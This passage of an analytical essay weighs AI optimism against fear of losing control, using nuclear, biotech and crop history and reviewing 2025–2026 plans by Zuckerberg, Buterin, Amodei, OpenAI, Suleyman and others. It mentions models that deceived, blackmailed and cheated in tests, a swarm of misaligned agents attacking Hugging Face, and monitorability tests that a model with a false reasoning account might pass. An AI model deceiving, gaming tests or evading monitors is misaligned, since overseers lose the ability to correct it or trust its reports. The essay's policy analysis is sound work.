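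Makarin, Qian and Wang estimated a much larger loss of life. They extended the earlier trend in construction and concluded that the world would have 389 more nuclear plants if Chernobyl had not happened. They also estimated that each plant could save more than 800,000 years of life by reducing air pollution. Reason's *Nuclear Energy Prevents Air Pollution and Saves Lives* reports the resulting total as more than 318 million years of life lost in democracies.

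That total is hard to reconcile with the American estimate. Even 10,000 deaths a year from replacing 104 reactors would be fewer than 100 per reactor, or about 4,000 per reactor over forty years. If each victim lost ten years of life, each reactor would account for about 40,000 lost years, a twentieth of the economists' figure. Some plants have several reactors, and coal does more harm in crowded countries, but the estimates still depend heavily on how deadly air pollution is assumed to be. The figure of 389 missing plants is uncertain too. Reactors take years to build, so the plants that opened in the early 1980s resulted from decisions made in the 1970s. By the late 1970s, American utilities had almost stopped ordering reactors because costs were rising and demand for electricity was growing more slowly than expected, so construction would probably have slowed even without Chernobyl.

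Some writers blame excessive regulation for the rising costs. In *Why Nuclear Power Has Been a Flop*, the engineer Jack Devanney criticizes the rule that plants must keep radiation "as low as reasonably achievable". If nuclear power becomes cheaper, regulators can require operators to spend the savings on more protection. Caution can even reduce safety. An earlier version of the economists' paper, *The Political Economic Effect of Chernobyl on Nuclear Energy Investment*, found that construction delays in democracies kept older and less safe reactors running longer.

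According to Marginal Revolution, fossil fuel companies and coal miners in the United States and Britain used the Chernobyl disaster to lobby successfully against new nuclear plants. This lends some plausibility to the general suspicion that warnings about technology are cover for other interests, but the reactor explosion showed a real danger, regardless of the coal industry's motives.

Accelerationists can reasonably use this history as a warning against overreaction. But the overreaction followed an accident in Ukraine, and a safer reactor there might have been the easiest way to keep Italy's reactors open. The restrictions may also have had a benefit. A reader of Crawford's draft argued that international controls had slowed the spread of nuclear weapons as well as nuclear power. Crawford doubted that more power plants would have spread weapons much faster, and neither offered figures.

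### Recombinant DNA

Biologists who learned to join DNA from different species in the early 1970s wrote safety rules before anyone was harmed. In July 1974, Paul Berg and ten colleagues published a letter asking scientists everywhere to postpone certain experiments. These included giving bacteria new resistance to antibiotics and joining DNA from tumour viruses to DNA that could multiply in bacteria. *E. coli*, the bacterium used in the laboratory, also lives in the human gut, so the scientists feared an altered strain might spread.

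In February 1975, about 140 people met at Asilomar in California and agreed that most recombinant DNA research could resume, though a few experiments remained off limits. Researchers would match their precautions to the estimated danger of each experiment and, for riskier work, use weakened bacteria that could not survive outside the laboratory. The US National Institutes of Health issued guidelines in June 1976 and later relaxed them as the fears faded. In 1978, scientists got bacteria to make human insulin, and American regulators approved it for patients in 1982.

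The pause therefore lasted about seven months and covered only part of the field, although some work had to wait longer for the guidelines. The field evidently still produced large benefits, and the pause may have helped by reassuring the public. James Watson, who signed the 1974 letter, later considered the moratorium a mistake because the feared epidemics never came. Although the precautions could explain their absence at first, researchers went on to do far more of this work under looser rules, again without an epidemic, so the original fears were probably exaggerated.

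People who want to control the pace of AI development often cite the Asilomar conference on recombinant DNA as a precedent. It shows that optimistic scientists can pause their research, agree on safeguards and start again. But these scientists were a small group who mostly depended on public money, and none of them was about to lose a market worth billions to a rival. They could also keep the modified bacteria in a laboratory while finding out how dangerous the bacteria were.

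### Golden rice and the cost of waiting

Golden rice is one of the best-known examples of caution that may have led to deaths. In 2000, scientists announced that they had engineered rice to produce beta-carotene, which the body turns into vitamin A. A lack of this vitamin blinds and kills children in poor countries. Justus Wesseler and David Zilberman (2014) estimated that ten years of delay had led to the loss of at least 1.4 million years of life in India alone. The Philippines approved commercial growing in 2021, but a court halted it in 2024.

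Glenn Davis Stone and Dominic Glover (2016) disputed the usual explanation for the delay, finding little evidence that activists had kept the rice from farmers. They argued that the rice had not been ready, partly because the test varieties yielded less than the ones farmers already grew. The first version also contained little beta-carotene, and an improved one did not appear until 2005. The estimated toll therefore depends on when the rice would have been ready without opposition and how many people would have eaten it. If breeders needed most of those ten years anyway, the opposition caused far fewer deaths than estimated.

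A reader of Crawford's draft blamed American drug regulators for the wait for Covid vaccines and thought that people could have had them by spring 2020. Scientists had designed some of the vaccines by then, so faster approval might well have saved many lives. But nobody yet knew how well they worked, and finding out took trials with tens of thousands of people. Accelerationists who count the deaths that a delay to AI would cause likewise need to show that a useful and reliable system would have been ready without the delay.

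### Rules written after the accidents

Parekh (2026), in *AI: The AI Existential Risk Essays*, uses history to argue against writing rules for superintelligence in advance. Machines surpassed people at flight, travel on land, arithmetic, chess and Go, and no existential crisis followed. People responded with licences, seat belts and air traffic control, and wrote the rules "years after deployment, once the edge cases were known". Parekh expects AI rules to develop through use in the same way.

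This is a fair description of most of the record. The United States had no federal aviation rules until 23 years after the Wright brothers' first powered flight, and steamboats ran for decades before an effective boiler law. Crawford agrees that much past progress in safety came only after people had died. But he thinks people need to anticipate dangers more as technology becomes more powerful, and he cites early work on AI risk as a welcome change.

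Safety measures do not always follow a disaster; the biologists at Asilomar, for example, acted without waiting for one. Regulators also apply the lessons of past accidents to new aircraft designs, which must be certified before airlines can carry passengers in them. Chess and Go are weak precedents too, since the winning programs could do nothing outside the game.

### When an error might be final

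The political scientist Aaron Wildavsky gave the classic defence of trial and error. He argued that if people may act only when they already know the result, they cannot act at all, and existing dangers will continue because nobody can try a remedy. Adam Thierer, who writes about technology policy, recommended Wildavsky's work in a comment on Crawford's draft and planned to apply it to AI. Crawford largely agreed but made an exception for existential risk, where "there is literally no way to learn or recover from mistakes".

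In all the reassuring cases, people could recover from their mistakes. Even if people survived losing control of a superintelligence, they might understand exactly what went wrong but be unable to use that knowledge.

Humanity's survival so far is also weaker evidence than it looks. The mathematician John von Neumann wrote in 1955 that the species seemed to have an inborn ability to come through such tests. But only a species that has survived can look back on its record, so people would see an unbroken run of survival whether they had been skilful or lucky. Nielsen quotes von Neumann's advice to rely on "a long sequence of small, correct decisions", but a sudden jump to superintelligence might leave no time for them.

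Sceptics answer, much as Agar did, that there will be no sudden jump. Companies release AI in steps, each model somewhat more capable than the last, and OpenAI has long defended this gradual approach as a way to help society adapt. Test pilots similarly fly a new aircraft slowly and gently before they try anything demanding. On this view, people will have learned from smaller failures, such as the attack on Hugging Face, before they have to control a superintelligence.

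This is the best reply to the disanalogy, and it may be right, but it holds only if strong systems fail in similar ways to weak ones. Airliners also developed in steps, but experience with unpressurised cabins had taught engineers too little about what repeated pressurisation would do to the Comet's windows. Nielsen gives the example of Admiral William Leahy, an explosives expert who was sure that the atomic bomb would never go off. Leahy's expertise was in a different kind of explosion. An AI that can overpower its operators may likewise fail in ways that weaker systems could not.

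Learning in steps also takes time. British regulators published their new fatigue rules more than two years after the crash near Naples, and American steamboat inspectors got a useful test 14 years after the first boiler law. AI companies often release new models within months of each other, and recursive self-improvement could shorten that interval further.

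## What people who hold both views propose

Many people who are both hopeful about AI and afraid of losing control of it have published plans. Nearly all of them expect AI to cure diseases and make people richer, but their plans range from releasing models faster to banning superintelligence. We can therefore predict little about what someone would do from knowing that they hold both attitudes.

The plans give some support to the claim that the two views are consistent, because they turn both into instructions that a company or government could follow. They are much weaker evidence that the benefits depend on control. Most of the planners assume this, so their agreement doesn't test it.

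### Giving superintelligence to everyone

Mark Zuckerberg, who runs Meta, asks for the least restraint in his essay *The Future is for Everyone* (10 August 2026). He hopes everyone will have a personal agent that knows their goals, a tutor with a doctorate in every subject, and the means to invent things and start businesses. He also expects AI to help scientists cure or prevent all diseases well before the end of the century.

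Zuckerberg's main fear, according to the headline of Axios' *Zuckerberg* (2026), is that one entity will have too much control. The entity could be a company, a government or an AI, so he sees losing control to AI as one case of a wider problem. He argues that no single superintelligence could be benevolent to everyone, because people want incompatible things. If only one person had a superintelligent lawyer, that person would win cases they ought to lose, whereas the courts would be fairer than they are now if everyone had one.

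Meta would therefore distribute its models widely, free or as cheaply as possible, and release some of them with open weights, which lets anyone run and modify a copy. Zuckerberg opposes any policy that delays American releases, even by a month. He would instead give the government unfinished versions of new models so it could fix weaknesses in important systems before the public gets the finished ones. Meta's independent directors would approve the safety criteria for releases.

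The lawyer example works because a court gives both sides a turn and has a judge. Biology is less symmetrical, because someone who releases an engineered virus needs to succeed only once, while the defenders have to make a vaccine and get it to billions of people. Zuckerberg would respond by regulating dangerous materials and approving treatments faster. He would also change the strategy if harmful cases began to appear, which is sensible only if people can survive the first cases.

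The plan is weakest on recursive self-improvement. Zuckerberg admits that a laboratory that refuses to let its AI improve itself will fall behind. He also says that a self-improving system might get 100 times as much intelligence out of the same electricity. He proposes building enough computing power that some can go to self-improvement while people direct the large majority of the intelligence. But at 100 times the efficiency, a system with just over 1 per cent of the world's computing power would have more intelligence than all other systems combined, and with 2 per cent it would have about two-thirds of the total. People would keep their majority only if their own agents received the same improvements almost immediately.

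Zuckerberg also reasons that if billions of people come to trust personal agents, developers must have solved alignment. Widespread use would show that agents were good at helping with what people ask for, but it would provide much less evidence about how a system behaves when it directs its own development. Tech Policy Press objects that the agents would still depend on infrastructure controlled by a handful of companies, so power might be less widely spread than it looked.

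### Speeding up defence

Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, shares Zuckerberg's fear of concentrated power but is more selective about which technologies to speed up. In his 2023 reply to Andreessen, he proposed defensive acceleration, or d/acc, which means developing technologies that protect people faster than technologies that help someone attack or dominate them. The idea comes from differential technological development, a principle Bostrom set out in 2002. Bostrom advised holding back dangerous technologies and speeding up beneficial ones, especially those that reduce existential risk, because the order in which inventions arrive can matter more than when any one of them arrives. For example, a vaccine platform is worth far more if it is developed before an engineered pandemic than after one.

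Buterin's examples include air filters that stop infections spreading indoors, software with mathematical proofs of security, and tools that help people judge whether a claim is true. Most of these would be useful even if AI turned out to be harmless. They also don't require anyone to decide which AI company is trustworthy, which appeals to people who distrust central authority.

Many technologies are hard to classify as defensive or offensive. A model that finds flaws in software helps whoever uses it first, and a hospital may take months to install a fix. Better filters and safer software would make some attacks by a superintelligence harder, but a system much better at planning than its opponents would look for unprotected routes. In 2023, Buterin put the chance of an AI catastrophe at around 10 per cent and thought people might eventually need to merge with machines to keep up.

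In January 2025 he revised the plan to allow for superintelligence arriving within a few years, possibly before defences were ready. He now favoured legal liability for the harm AI does and, if that proved too weak, a "soft pause" that would cut the world's available computing power by 90 to 99 per cent for a year or two. Large AI chips would need new signatures every week from several international bodies to keep running. The signatures would authorise either every chip or none, so nobody could exempt a favoured user. This is a strong restraint for him to propose, since he usually argues for decentralisation. The pause also depends on manufacturers having fitted the controls to most of the world's chips before the emergency begins.

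### How Amodei came to favour pacing

Dario Amodei has come to favour more restraint over two years while keeping the same hopes for AI. In his October 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*, he guessed that AI could compress 50 to 100 years of progress in biology and medicine into five to ten.

In *The Adolescence of Technology* (January 2026), Amodei described the dangers by imagining that a country of 50 million people suddenly appeared, each more capable than any Nobel Prize winner and working at least ten times faster than everyone else. They might be hostile, or might obey a terrorist or dictator. Even if they were peaceful, they might put most other people out of work.

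Amodei rejected the idea that AI cannot do anything dangerous unprompted, since models have already deceived, blackmailed and cheated in tests. He also rejected the argument that training must make AI seek power. He thought this argument assumes that a model single-mindedly pursues one goal, while real models pick up a jumble of humanlike personalities from their training text. A few of those personalities could be paranoid or violent, though, and a model might show them only after its release. Amodei thought the odds of success were good. He recommended starting with limited rules, because the sceptics might be right and heavy regulation can backfire. He left room for stronger rules if the evidence of danger grew.

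In June, Amodei expressed concern in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that politics moves too slowly, comparing governments to Treebeard, the tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who takes a whole day to say hello. The same month, Anthropic said it would support a pause in development if several well-funded laboratories in more than one country agreed to stop on the same terms, according to Fortune (2026).

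In July 2026, 1,171 employees of leading AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier*, including Amodei, Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI and Shengjia Zhao, the chief scientist of Meta AI. *Pacing the Frontier* says that "to realize AI's potential", people may need "the option to buy time" to deal with risks and strengthen oversight. Because no company or country wants to slow down alone, it asks the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for deliberately limiting the speed of frontier development so that safeguards can keep up.

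People who disagree about whether to slow down could all sign this, because it calls for a way to slow AI development without specifying when to use it. Some signatories would go much further. Leo Gao of OpenAI commented that people must coordinate to slow the race in order to survive. John Schulman, chief scientist of the AI company Thinking Machines, wanted laboratories to start designing the mechanisms without waiting for the government.

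By September, Amodei wanted to slow AI development, and gave two reasons in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026). AI had been advancing much faster since the summer because it was helping to build its successors, and the attack on Hugging Face had shown what badly aligned agents could do together. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a similar swarm might be able to take over much of the internet. He still believed that AI could cure most major diseases in five to ten years, and mentioned that his father had died of a disease that became curable a few years later.

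Amodei thought that a slowdown would have made little sense in 2023, when models were too weak to deceive anyone or act coherently. Studying their alignment would have been like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Researchers can learn from how current models misbehave, so extra time would now be useful, and he estimated that a year or two would greatly reduce the risk. This explains what a pause would be for, but it also means that the best time to slow down comes when the models are already dangerous.

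Under his three-part plan, companies would give outside evaluators roughly the access employees have, democratic countries would coordinate on safety standards and limits, and those countries would then seek agreements with authoritarian governments. Anthropic immediately committed to giving outside evaluators this access.

### What a waiting period achieves

On 30 November, Amodei (2026) outlined possible legislation in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. It would require risk assessments, independent tests and embedded evaluators, and let the government block a model that posed an unacceptable risk. The most novel element is a speed limit on recursive self-improvement. After training a significantly more capable model, a company would have to wait before using it to improve later models. Amodei suggested an initial wait of 60 to 90 days, which an expert agency could lengthen.

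Anthropic is trying a 14-day version, which restricts the use of a new model for capabilities research but lets safety researchers use it from the first day. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) reports that this is much shorter than Amodei's own recommendation, and that METR found AI was making Anthropic's models improve nearly twice as fast. The restriction gives safety research a small head start, although a tool that finds bugs in training software helps both kinds of research.

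A 14-day wait delays progress by less than 14 days because research continues with the older model. If the new model would have made research 50 per cent faster, the older model does in 14 days what the new one would have done in a little over nine, so the company loses less than five days. With a 60-day wait, it would lose 20 days. The loss is larger when each model is a bigger improvement on the last, which is when a speed limit matters most.

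In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (2026), Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimated the effect of repeating the wait for every new model. The table gives the median estimates from the group's model, which are very uncertain.

| Length of the wait | Delay to fully automated AI research | Delay to automating nearly all white-collar work |
|---|---|---|
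| 14 days | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks |
| 60–90 days | About 2 months | 3.5–5 months |

Anthropic's six-week delay to pretraining gains even less time in the same model, two or three days, because other research continues. Amodei wanted an extra year or two. If these figures are roughly right, the full 60 to 90 days would provide less than half a year of that, and the rest would have to come from blocking dangerous models or from agreements between companies and countries.

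Häggström had already compared Amodei's September plan to slowing from 90 kilometres an hour to 50 in thick fog near the Grand Canyon, when the driver ought to stop. After the November essay, Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, raised the slower speed from 50 to 85. He assumed, which he considered optimistic, that six more generations of Claude separate the start of rapid self-improvement from a dangerous level of ability. With a 14-day wait for each generation, the total delay would be 84 days, even if all research stopped during the waits.

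A waiting period also needs a definition of a "significantly" better model. A company could avoid the wait by releasing a series of upgrades too small to trigger the rule. Lifland's estimates assume that the wait applies to every small improvement, so a looser rule would gain less time than he estimates.

Lifland's larger objection concerns China. Amodei calls stopping or pausing AI "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might then build it first. He thinks the right choices can make the risks very small. Lifland thinks making them that small would take many years of slower development, far longer than the American lead over China, so the United States would need an international agreement. He would pause AI research as soon as possible to gain time and to show China that the United States was serious about an agreement. If the negotiations failed and China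 seemed determined to race, he would resume research as slowly as possible without losing the race. A pause lasting months could use up much of a short lead, so the two men disagree partly over whether pausing would make China more cooperative or help it catch up.

### Limits that move

OpenAI would limit both how far and how quickly AI gets ahead of people. On the same day as Amodei's second essay, Altman and Brockman wrote that it was imperative to continue building smarter AI. But they would "rather never build superintelligence" than give up control of the future, as Constantin reports. The limit would loosen as safety methods improved and people became more capable. Before its AI passed each set level of ability, a developer would have to show that its safeguards were good enough for the next stage.

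The first threshold would depend on monitorability, which is how well people can tell what a model is doing and why. Testers could, for example, give a model a hundred chances to cheat and count how many of its cheats the monitors catch. A model that people could no longer monitor would have to wait, however useful it was. Monitorability is a reasonable place to begin because people cannot correct behaviour they don't notice. But testers can only count the cheats they know about, and a model that writes a false account of its reasoning might pass.

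Developers also need a way to tell how capable a model is. OpenAI favours perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. Pachocki (2026) argues in *Perplexity and Intelligence* that most techniques in modern AI draw on intelligence that comes from one simple process, training a system to predict a very large body of text. If so, perplexity should track the source of a model's other abilities.

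A language model gives every possible next word a probability. If it gives the words that actually come next the probabilities p₁, p₂ and so on up to pₙ, its perplexity is

(p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ)^(−1/n)

Suppose a model gives the three words in a passage probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8. These multiply to 1/64, so the perplexity is the cube root of 64, or 4. On average, the model was as uncertain as if it had been choosing among four equally likely words. A better model might give the same words probabilities of 1/2, 1/2 and 1/4. These multiply to 1/16, so its perplexity is about 2.5. A perfect predictor would have a perplexity of 1.

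Perplexity has an advantage over computing power, the usual basis for limits on AI. A cap on computing power can miss a large improvement that comes from better methods, which let developers get more from the same chips. Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) welcomes the measure and thanks OpenAI for publishing scores useful to its competitors, but points out two problems.

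Scores from different companies are hard to compare, partly because models read text in pieces called tokens, which may be whole words or parts of words. A third model might give the passage above the same overall probability as the first, 1/64, but read it as six tokens. Its perplexity would be the sixth root of 64, which is 2, so it would look twice as good as the first model without predicting the passage any better. Regulators could correct for this by using the number of characters instead of tokens, but the companies also train on different data, and a model that has already seen the test passage will score well on it.

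The other problem is that perplexity measures only pretraining. OpenAI's graph shows little difference between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which came out almost three years later. Most of the progress in between came from training after pretraining, including training models to reason at length. A cap set slightly beyond GPT-4 in 2023 would therefore have allowed most of what OpenAI achieved by late 2025. Scores have been improving quickly again since GPT-5.3, so a cap would restrain OpenAI's current models more than it would have restrained the earlier ones.

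Nobody knows in advance what a model with a given perplexity score will be able to do, either. Eliezer Yudkowsky, quoted in Don't Worry About the Vase, observes that no one predicted which abilities would appear at which point on the graph. Perplexity might work better as an alarm than as a limit, with a large improvement requiring a company to stop and test whether people can still monitor the model.

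OpenAI does not say where the first limit should be, who would check that companies obey it, or what would happen if one didn't. It wants society to decide how far AI should surpass people. Leaving the number open is defensible while nobody can connect scores to dangers, but until the limit has a number, companies cannot break it. Downes had grounds for concluding that there were no limits. The promise to relax the limit as people become more capable is also a problem if it counts what people can do with the help of AI, because every new model would then raise the limit for the next one.

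### Limits on the kind of AI

Mustafa Suleyman, who leads Microsoft's AI division, proposes limiting the kind of superintelligence people build. In a November 2025 essay, he called for "humanist superintelligence", meaning very advanced AI that always serves people and works within set bounds. It would mostly focus on particular problems. A medical system, for instance, might diagnose rare diseases better than any doctor without being able to run a company or redesign itself. Suleyman also hoped AI would help produce plentiful clean energy. He feared an autonomous system with no limits, and said he had met nobody with a reassuring answer to how people would contain something designed to keep getting smarter than they are.

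Specialised AI could deliver a good part of the abundance that optimists expect, and its work can be easier to check, since people can check a diagnosis more easily than a plan for the whole economy. But present systems get much of their skill from broad training, and a developer might build a medical system by taking a general model and restricting what it may do. A thief or a careless customer could still unlock the wider abilities. A company that sold only narrow systems might also lose business to one that sold a general assistant, so the restriction would probably need to apply to everyone.

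*Meta AI chief makes dire warning over impact of superintelligence on humans* (Giella, 2026) reports on a post of 22 November 2026 in which Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, named two things to avoid: "fully unconstrained recursive self-improvement" and AI a thousand times smarter than people in every field. He found it hard to imagine people keeping control over either. Wang wanted technology that gives everyone more agency, rejected a "handover" of society to AI, and called it lazy to treat superintelligence as inevitable.

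Wang's warning is in tension with Zuckerberg's plan to spend some of Meta's computing power on self-improvement, though the two are compatible if Meta constrains the process. The figure of a thousand mainly conveys an enormous gap. No one could enforce it as a limit, because there is no agreed way to measure how many times smarter one mind is than another. It also leaves a very wide range of smaller gaps open to dispute, since a system only twice as capable as the best experts in every field might already be impossible to supervise.

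### Prohibition until people agree it is safe

The Statement on Superintelligence, which the Future of Life Institute published in October 2025, calls for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is "broad scientific consensus that it will be done safely and controllably" and "strong public buy-in". It does not reject AI in general, and it begins by saying that AI tools may bring unprecedented health and prosperity. The concerns it lists include lost jobs and freedoms, loss of control, and extinction. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio signed it, as did people with little else in common, such as Prince Harry and the political strategist Steve Bannon. More than 100,000 others later added their names.

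Ordinary AI could continue to improve medicine and science under such a ban, but it would be hard to know when to lift it. Researchers are clearly far from a consensus now, given how many put the chance of extinction at 5 per cent or more. A "broad" consensus might mean 70 per cent of them or 95, and someone would have to decide whose opinion counts. Public support could mean a poll, a vote in parliament or a referendum, and it might differ from country to country. If either condition were never met, the ban would be permanent and people would never get whatever only superintelligence could provide. For this reason, a long wait counts as a loss in Bostrom's model for people now alive.

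Yudkowsky and Soares want an international halt and are more specific about how to enforce it. Researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute drafted an agreement in November 2025 under which a coalition led by the United States and China would ban training runs above 10²⁴ calculations. Owners of more than about 16 top-end AI chips would have to keep them in monitored facilities. Yudkowsky and Soares hope people would use the time to find safer routes to a great future, such as making some humans intelligent enough to solve alignment.

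A fixed cap on calculations weakens as methods improve. If the computing power needed for a given result halved every year, after five years a training run at the cap would achieve what now takes 32 times the cap. The draft therefore also restricts research into better methods. Governments can count chips and inspect large buildings, but enforcing the limits on research would intrude far more on scientists' work. Yudkowsky and Soares also accept that countries might have to destroy a data centre whose owners refused to stop, which could start the kind of war that an agreement is meant to prevent.

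Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar have sought a ban through a bill in the US Congress. An American law could bind the companies with the strongest models but not developers in China. If Lifland is right that making AI safe would take many more years than the American lead allows, a national ban would have to be a first step towards an international one.

### Who decides, and when to stop

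Almost no one in this group would let AI systems build their successors without human involvement. Amodei calls that dangerous and ill-advised, Wang does not see how people could keep control of the process, and Zuckerberg worries that it could produce a single superintelligence. They also agree that a company will fall behind if it slows down alone. OpenAI and Zuckerberg disagree about limits, but both want power over AI to be widely spread.

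They disagree about who should have the final say and about what would justify stopping:

| Proposal | Who decides | When development stops |
|---|---|---|
| Zuckerberg | Individuals, with company boards overseeing releases | If self-improving AI shows signs of harmful behaviour, laboratories "coordinate and adjust" |
| Buterin | International bodies that authorise chips | In an emergency, for a year or two |
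| Amodei | Companies now, with government agencies later | If a model poses an unacceptable risk |
| OpenAI | Companies by agreement, and society on the final limit | At each threshold, until safeguards are good enough |
| Statement on Superintelligence | Scientists and the public | Before superintelligence, until both agree |
| Yudkowsky and Soares | Governments, by treaty | Now |

Much of the disagreement is about the burden of proof. Suppose a new model passes nine safety tests and the tenth is inconclusive. Zuckerberg would probably release it and watch for problems. Amodei would keep it away from capabilities research for a while, and a regulator could block it if the risk looked unacceptable. Under OpenAI's rule, the developer could not move past a threshold if the tenth test was for monitorability. Supporters of a prohibition would want the safety question answered before anyone trained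 a model that strong.

Some of the plans would also undermine each other. Zuckerberg thinks the greatest danger is laboratories training powerful models and keeping them to themselves, because nobody else could then check those models. Anthropic and OpenAI have both held models back, citing safety. A company cannot recall a model's weights after publishing them, so if Meta openly released a very capable model, a waiting period at Anthropic would do little to delay others who wanted to build on Meta's model. Restricting strong models to a few approved companies would make it easier to pace development, but it would also concentrate power in the way Zuckerberg and Buterin fear.

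Amodei writes that Anthropic would stop altogether if it came to believe that building AI safely was impossible, and Altman and Brockman say they would rather go without superintelligence than surrender control. In both cases, the people who would lose most by stopping would judge whether to stop. Embedded evaluators could see the same evidence and report it, but their role is to check the company's work, and they cannot halt it. Lifland expects bitter arguments over any government decision to block a model, since nobody can yet measure the risk well, but still prefers government decisions to trusting companies to weigh the dangers of their own products.

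## Whether safety concern is a cover for other aims

People who propose limits on AI face two different accusations. The ideological charge is that they dislike technological progress and use safety as a respectable reason to obstruct it. The commercial charge is that leading AI companies talk about catastrophe to get rules their rivals cannot afford to follow. Both charges are unlikely to fit the same person or company, because someone who hates progress has no reason to protect Anthropic's market share, and a company hoping to dominate AI wants AI to succeed. But each could be true of different people, and an economic theory from 1983 explains how such people can end up supporting the same law.

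### Bootleggers and Baptists

Bruce Yandle, an economist who had worked in American regulatory agencies, set out the theory in the article "Bootleggers and Baptists". His example was laws that closed liquor stores on Sundays. Baptists supported them because they thought drinking was wrong. Bootleggers, who sold alcohol illegally, gained because they had no legal competition for one day a week. The two groups never had to meet. The Baptists supplied a moral argument that politicians could repeat in public, which the bootleggers could hardly have supplied themselves.

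Interested parties often influence the details of a rule more than its purpose. In the late 1970s, American environmentalists wanted power stations to emit less sulphur. New plants could have done this cheaply by burning low-sulphur coal from the West, but the government in effect made them install expensive cleaning equipment whatever coal they burned. This protected the eastern mines, whose coal contained more sulphur. The environmentalists were right that sulphur was harmful, but the public paid more than it needed to.

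Andreessen applied Yandle's theory to AI in the 2023 essay *Why AI Will Save the World*. In his account, the Baptists were people who sincerely believed that AI threatened humanity, and the bootleggers were chief executives who would make more money if the government licensed a few AI companies and kept out startups and open-source software. He added that people paid salaries or grants to spread alarm about AI were probably bootleggers too. He expected the bootleggers to win. He thought the big banks had won in the same way after the 2008 financial crisis, when rules meant to restrain them left them larger.

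Andreessen accepted that Baptists can be sincere and even correct while bootleggers use them as cover. So the theory gives no reason to think the fear of losing control is mistaken. Andreessen argued separately that it is mistaken because AI has no goals of its own.

### The accusers

In October 2025 David Sacks, then President Trump's adviser on AI and cryptocurrency, responded to Clark's talk on optimism and fear by accusing Anthropic of "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". Sacks blamed the company for a rush of state laws that he said were damaging startups. Amodei replied that SB 53, the California law Anthropic had supported, exempted companies with annual revenue below $500 million.

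The next month, Anthropic reported that hackers it linked to the Chinese state had used Claude to automate much of a spying campaign. When a US senator called for urgent regulation, Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, told him, "You're being played by people who want regulatory capture." LeCun thought their real target was open-source models, which Meta was releasing at the time.

Aidan Gomez runs Cohere, a Canadian company that sells AI models to businesses. Jordan Mills (2026) reports in *AI Safety Regulation Pushed by OpenAI and Anthropic* that Gomez responded to Amodei's September essay on pacing by calling the proposals something like a disguised anti-competitive scheme. Gomez objected that "market-dominant" laboratories would define the safety standards for everyone else.

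Sacks, who now co-chairs the president's science and technology council, repeated the accusation on 30 November 2026, after Amodei's second essay. *AI leaders beg* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) reports his argument that audits and risk assessments are fixed costs that large laboratories can absorb and small firms can't. Fixed costs do take a larger share of a small firm's revenue. If compliance costs $10 million a year, it takes 0.1 per cent of revenue from a company that earns $10 billion and 20 per cent from one that earns $50 million.

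Some critics on the left make a related charge but want more regulation. Noah (2026), in *There's a Right Way to Regulate AI—and a Very Wrong Way*, calls Trump a fool for thinking that AI needs no rules, but doesn't want Anthropic and OpenAI to supply them. In "The Politics of Superintelligence", a 2025 essay for *Noema*, James O'Sullivan argued that talk of superintelligence, whether hopeful or fearful, makes one future seem inevitable and makes the people building it seem the only ones fit to manage it, while surveillance, working conditions and other present uses of power get less public attention. His complaint is about who gets authority, so a law that exempted all American startups would not address it.

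Hoes and Gilardi's experiments don't settle this, because they tested whether warnings of extinction distract individuals, not whether the warnings give technology executives more influence over governments.

### What a motive can show

Even if every company that calls for limits wants to hurt its rivals, superintelligence could still be impossible to control. Companies that make smoke alarms profit from the fear of fire, but fire is still a real danger. People can check an argument's premises and reasoning without knowing anything about the finances of the person who makes it.

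Testimony is different because listeners can't check it and must rely on the speaker. Suppose a listener thinks there is a 10 per cent chance that a new model is dangerous, and then its developer says it is. A developer with nothing to gain might give this warning 90 per cent of the time if the model were dangerous and 10 per cent of the time if it were not. The listener should then raise the estimate to 50 per cent. If the developer profits from alarm and would give the warning 60 per cent of the time even if the model were not dangerous, the estimate should rise only to about 14 per cent.

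Anthropic's profit motive makes its warnings weaker evidence of danger, but it doesn't make them evidence of safety. A company that sells a model also has an interest in saying that the model is safe, so anyone who discounts Anthropic's warnings because of its profits should discount its reassurances too.

Independent checks can restore much of the value that a company's warnings lose when people doubt its motives. VandeHei and Allen report that on 30 November Anthropic disclosed that unreleased Claude models had found a new way to attack the mathematics behind new encryption standards. Outside experts noted that the attack needs impractical amounts of computing power, but cryptographers were alarmed enough to set up an emergency review group. People can learn from that group's findings without trusting Anthropic's motives.

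The charges also have testable implications. If safety advocates dislike progress, they should oppose it in other fields. If companies are only seeking an advantage, people with nothing to sell should not share their fears, the companies should avoid measures that cost them money, and the rules they draft should burden their rivals more than the companies themselves.

### What safety funders pay for

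One of the largest funders of AI safety also funds efforts to speed up economic growth, which is the clearest evidence against the charge that safety concern is a cover for an anti-growth ideology. In March 2025, Open Philanthropy (renamed Coefficient Giving that November) launched the Abundance and Growth Fund, which planned to spend $120 million over three years to accelerate growth and scientific progress and lower the cost of living. The fund supports, for example, people who want to make it easier to build homes and energy infrastructure. Much of the money came from Good Ventures, the foundation of Cari Tuna and Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz.

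Open Philanthropy was paying for campaigns to build more housing about a decade before it created its fund for growth, and well before accelerationists began to attack it. This history counts against the idea, which a suspicious person might hold, that the fund is a convenient answer to accusations that the foundation hates progress. The sum is modest by the standards of large foundations, which might show that growth is not its first priority, but a foundation that disliked progress would have no reason to spend anything on growth.

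One foundation's views don't represent a whole movement, but Yudkowsky and Soares also favour nuclear power and biotechnology. Some other critics of AI distrust economic growth or large technology companies in general. The charge that safety concern is a cover for ideology may well be true of those critics, but it is false of the people who have funded and led much of the work on existential risk.

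Many advocates also say openly that they want to restrict AI development. The Statement on Superintelligence calls for a prohibition, and Yudkowsky and Soares call for a halt. Their opponents can argue that slowing AI would be a mistake, but not that these advocates are hiding their wish to slow it.

### People with nothing to sell

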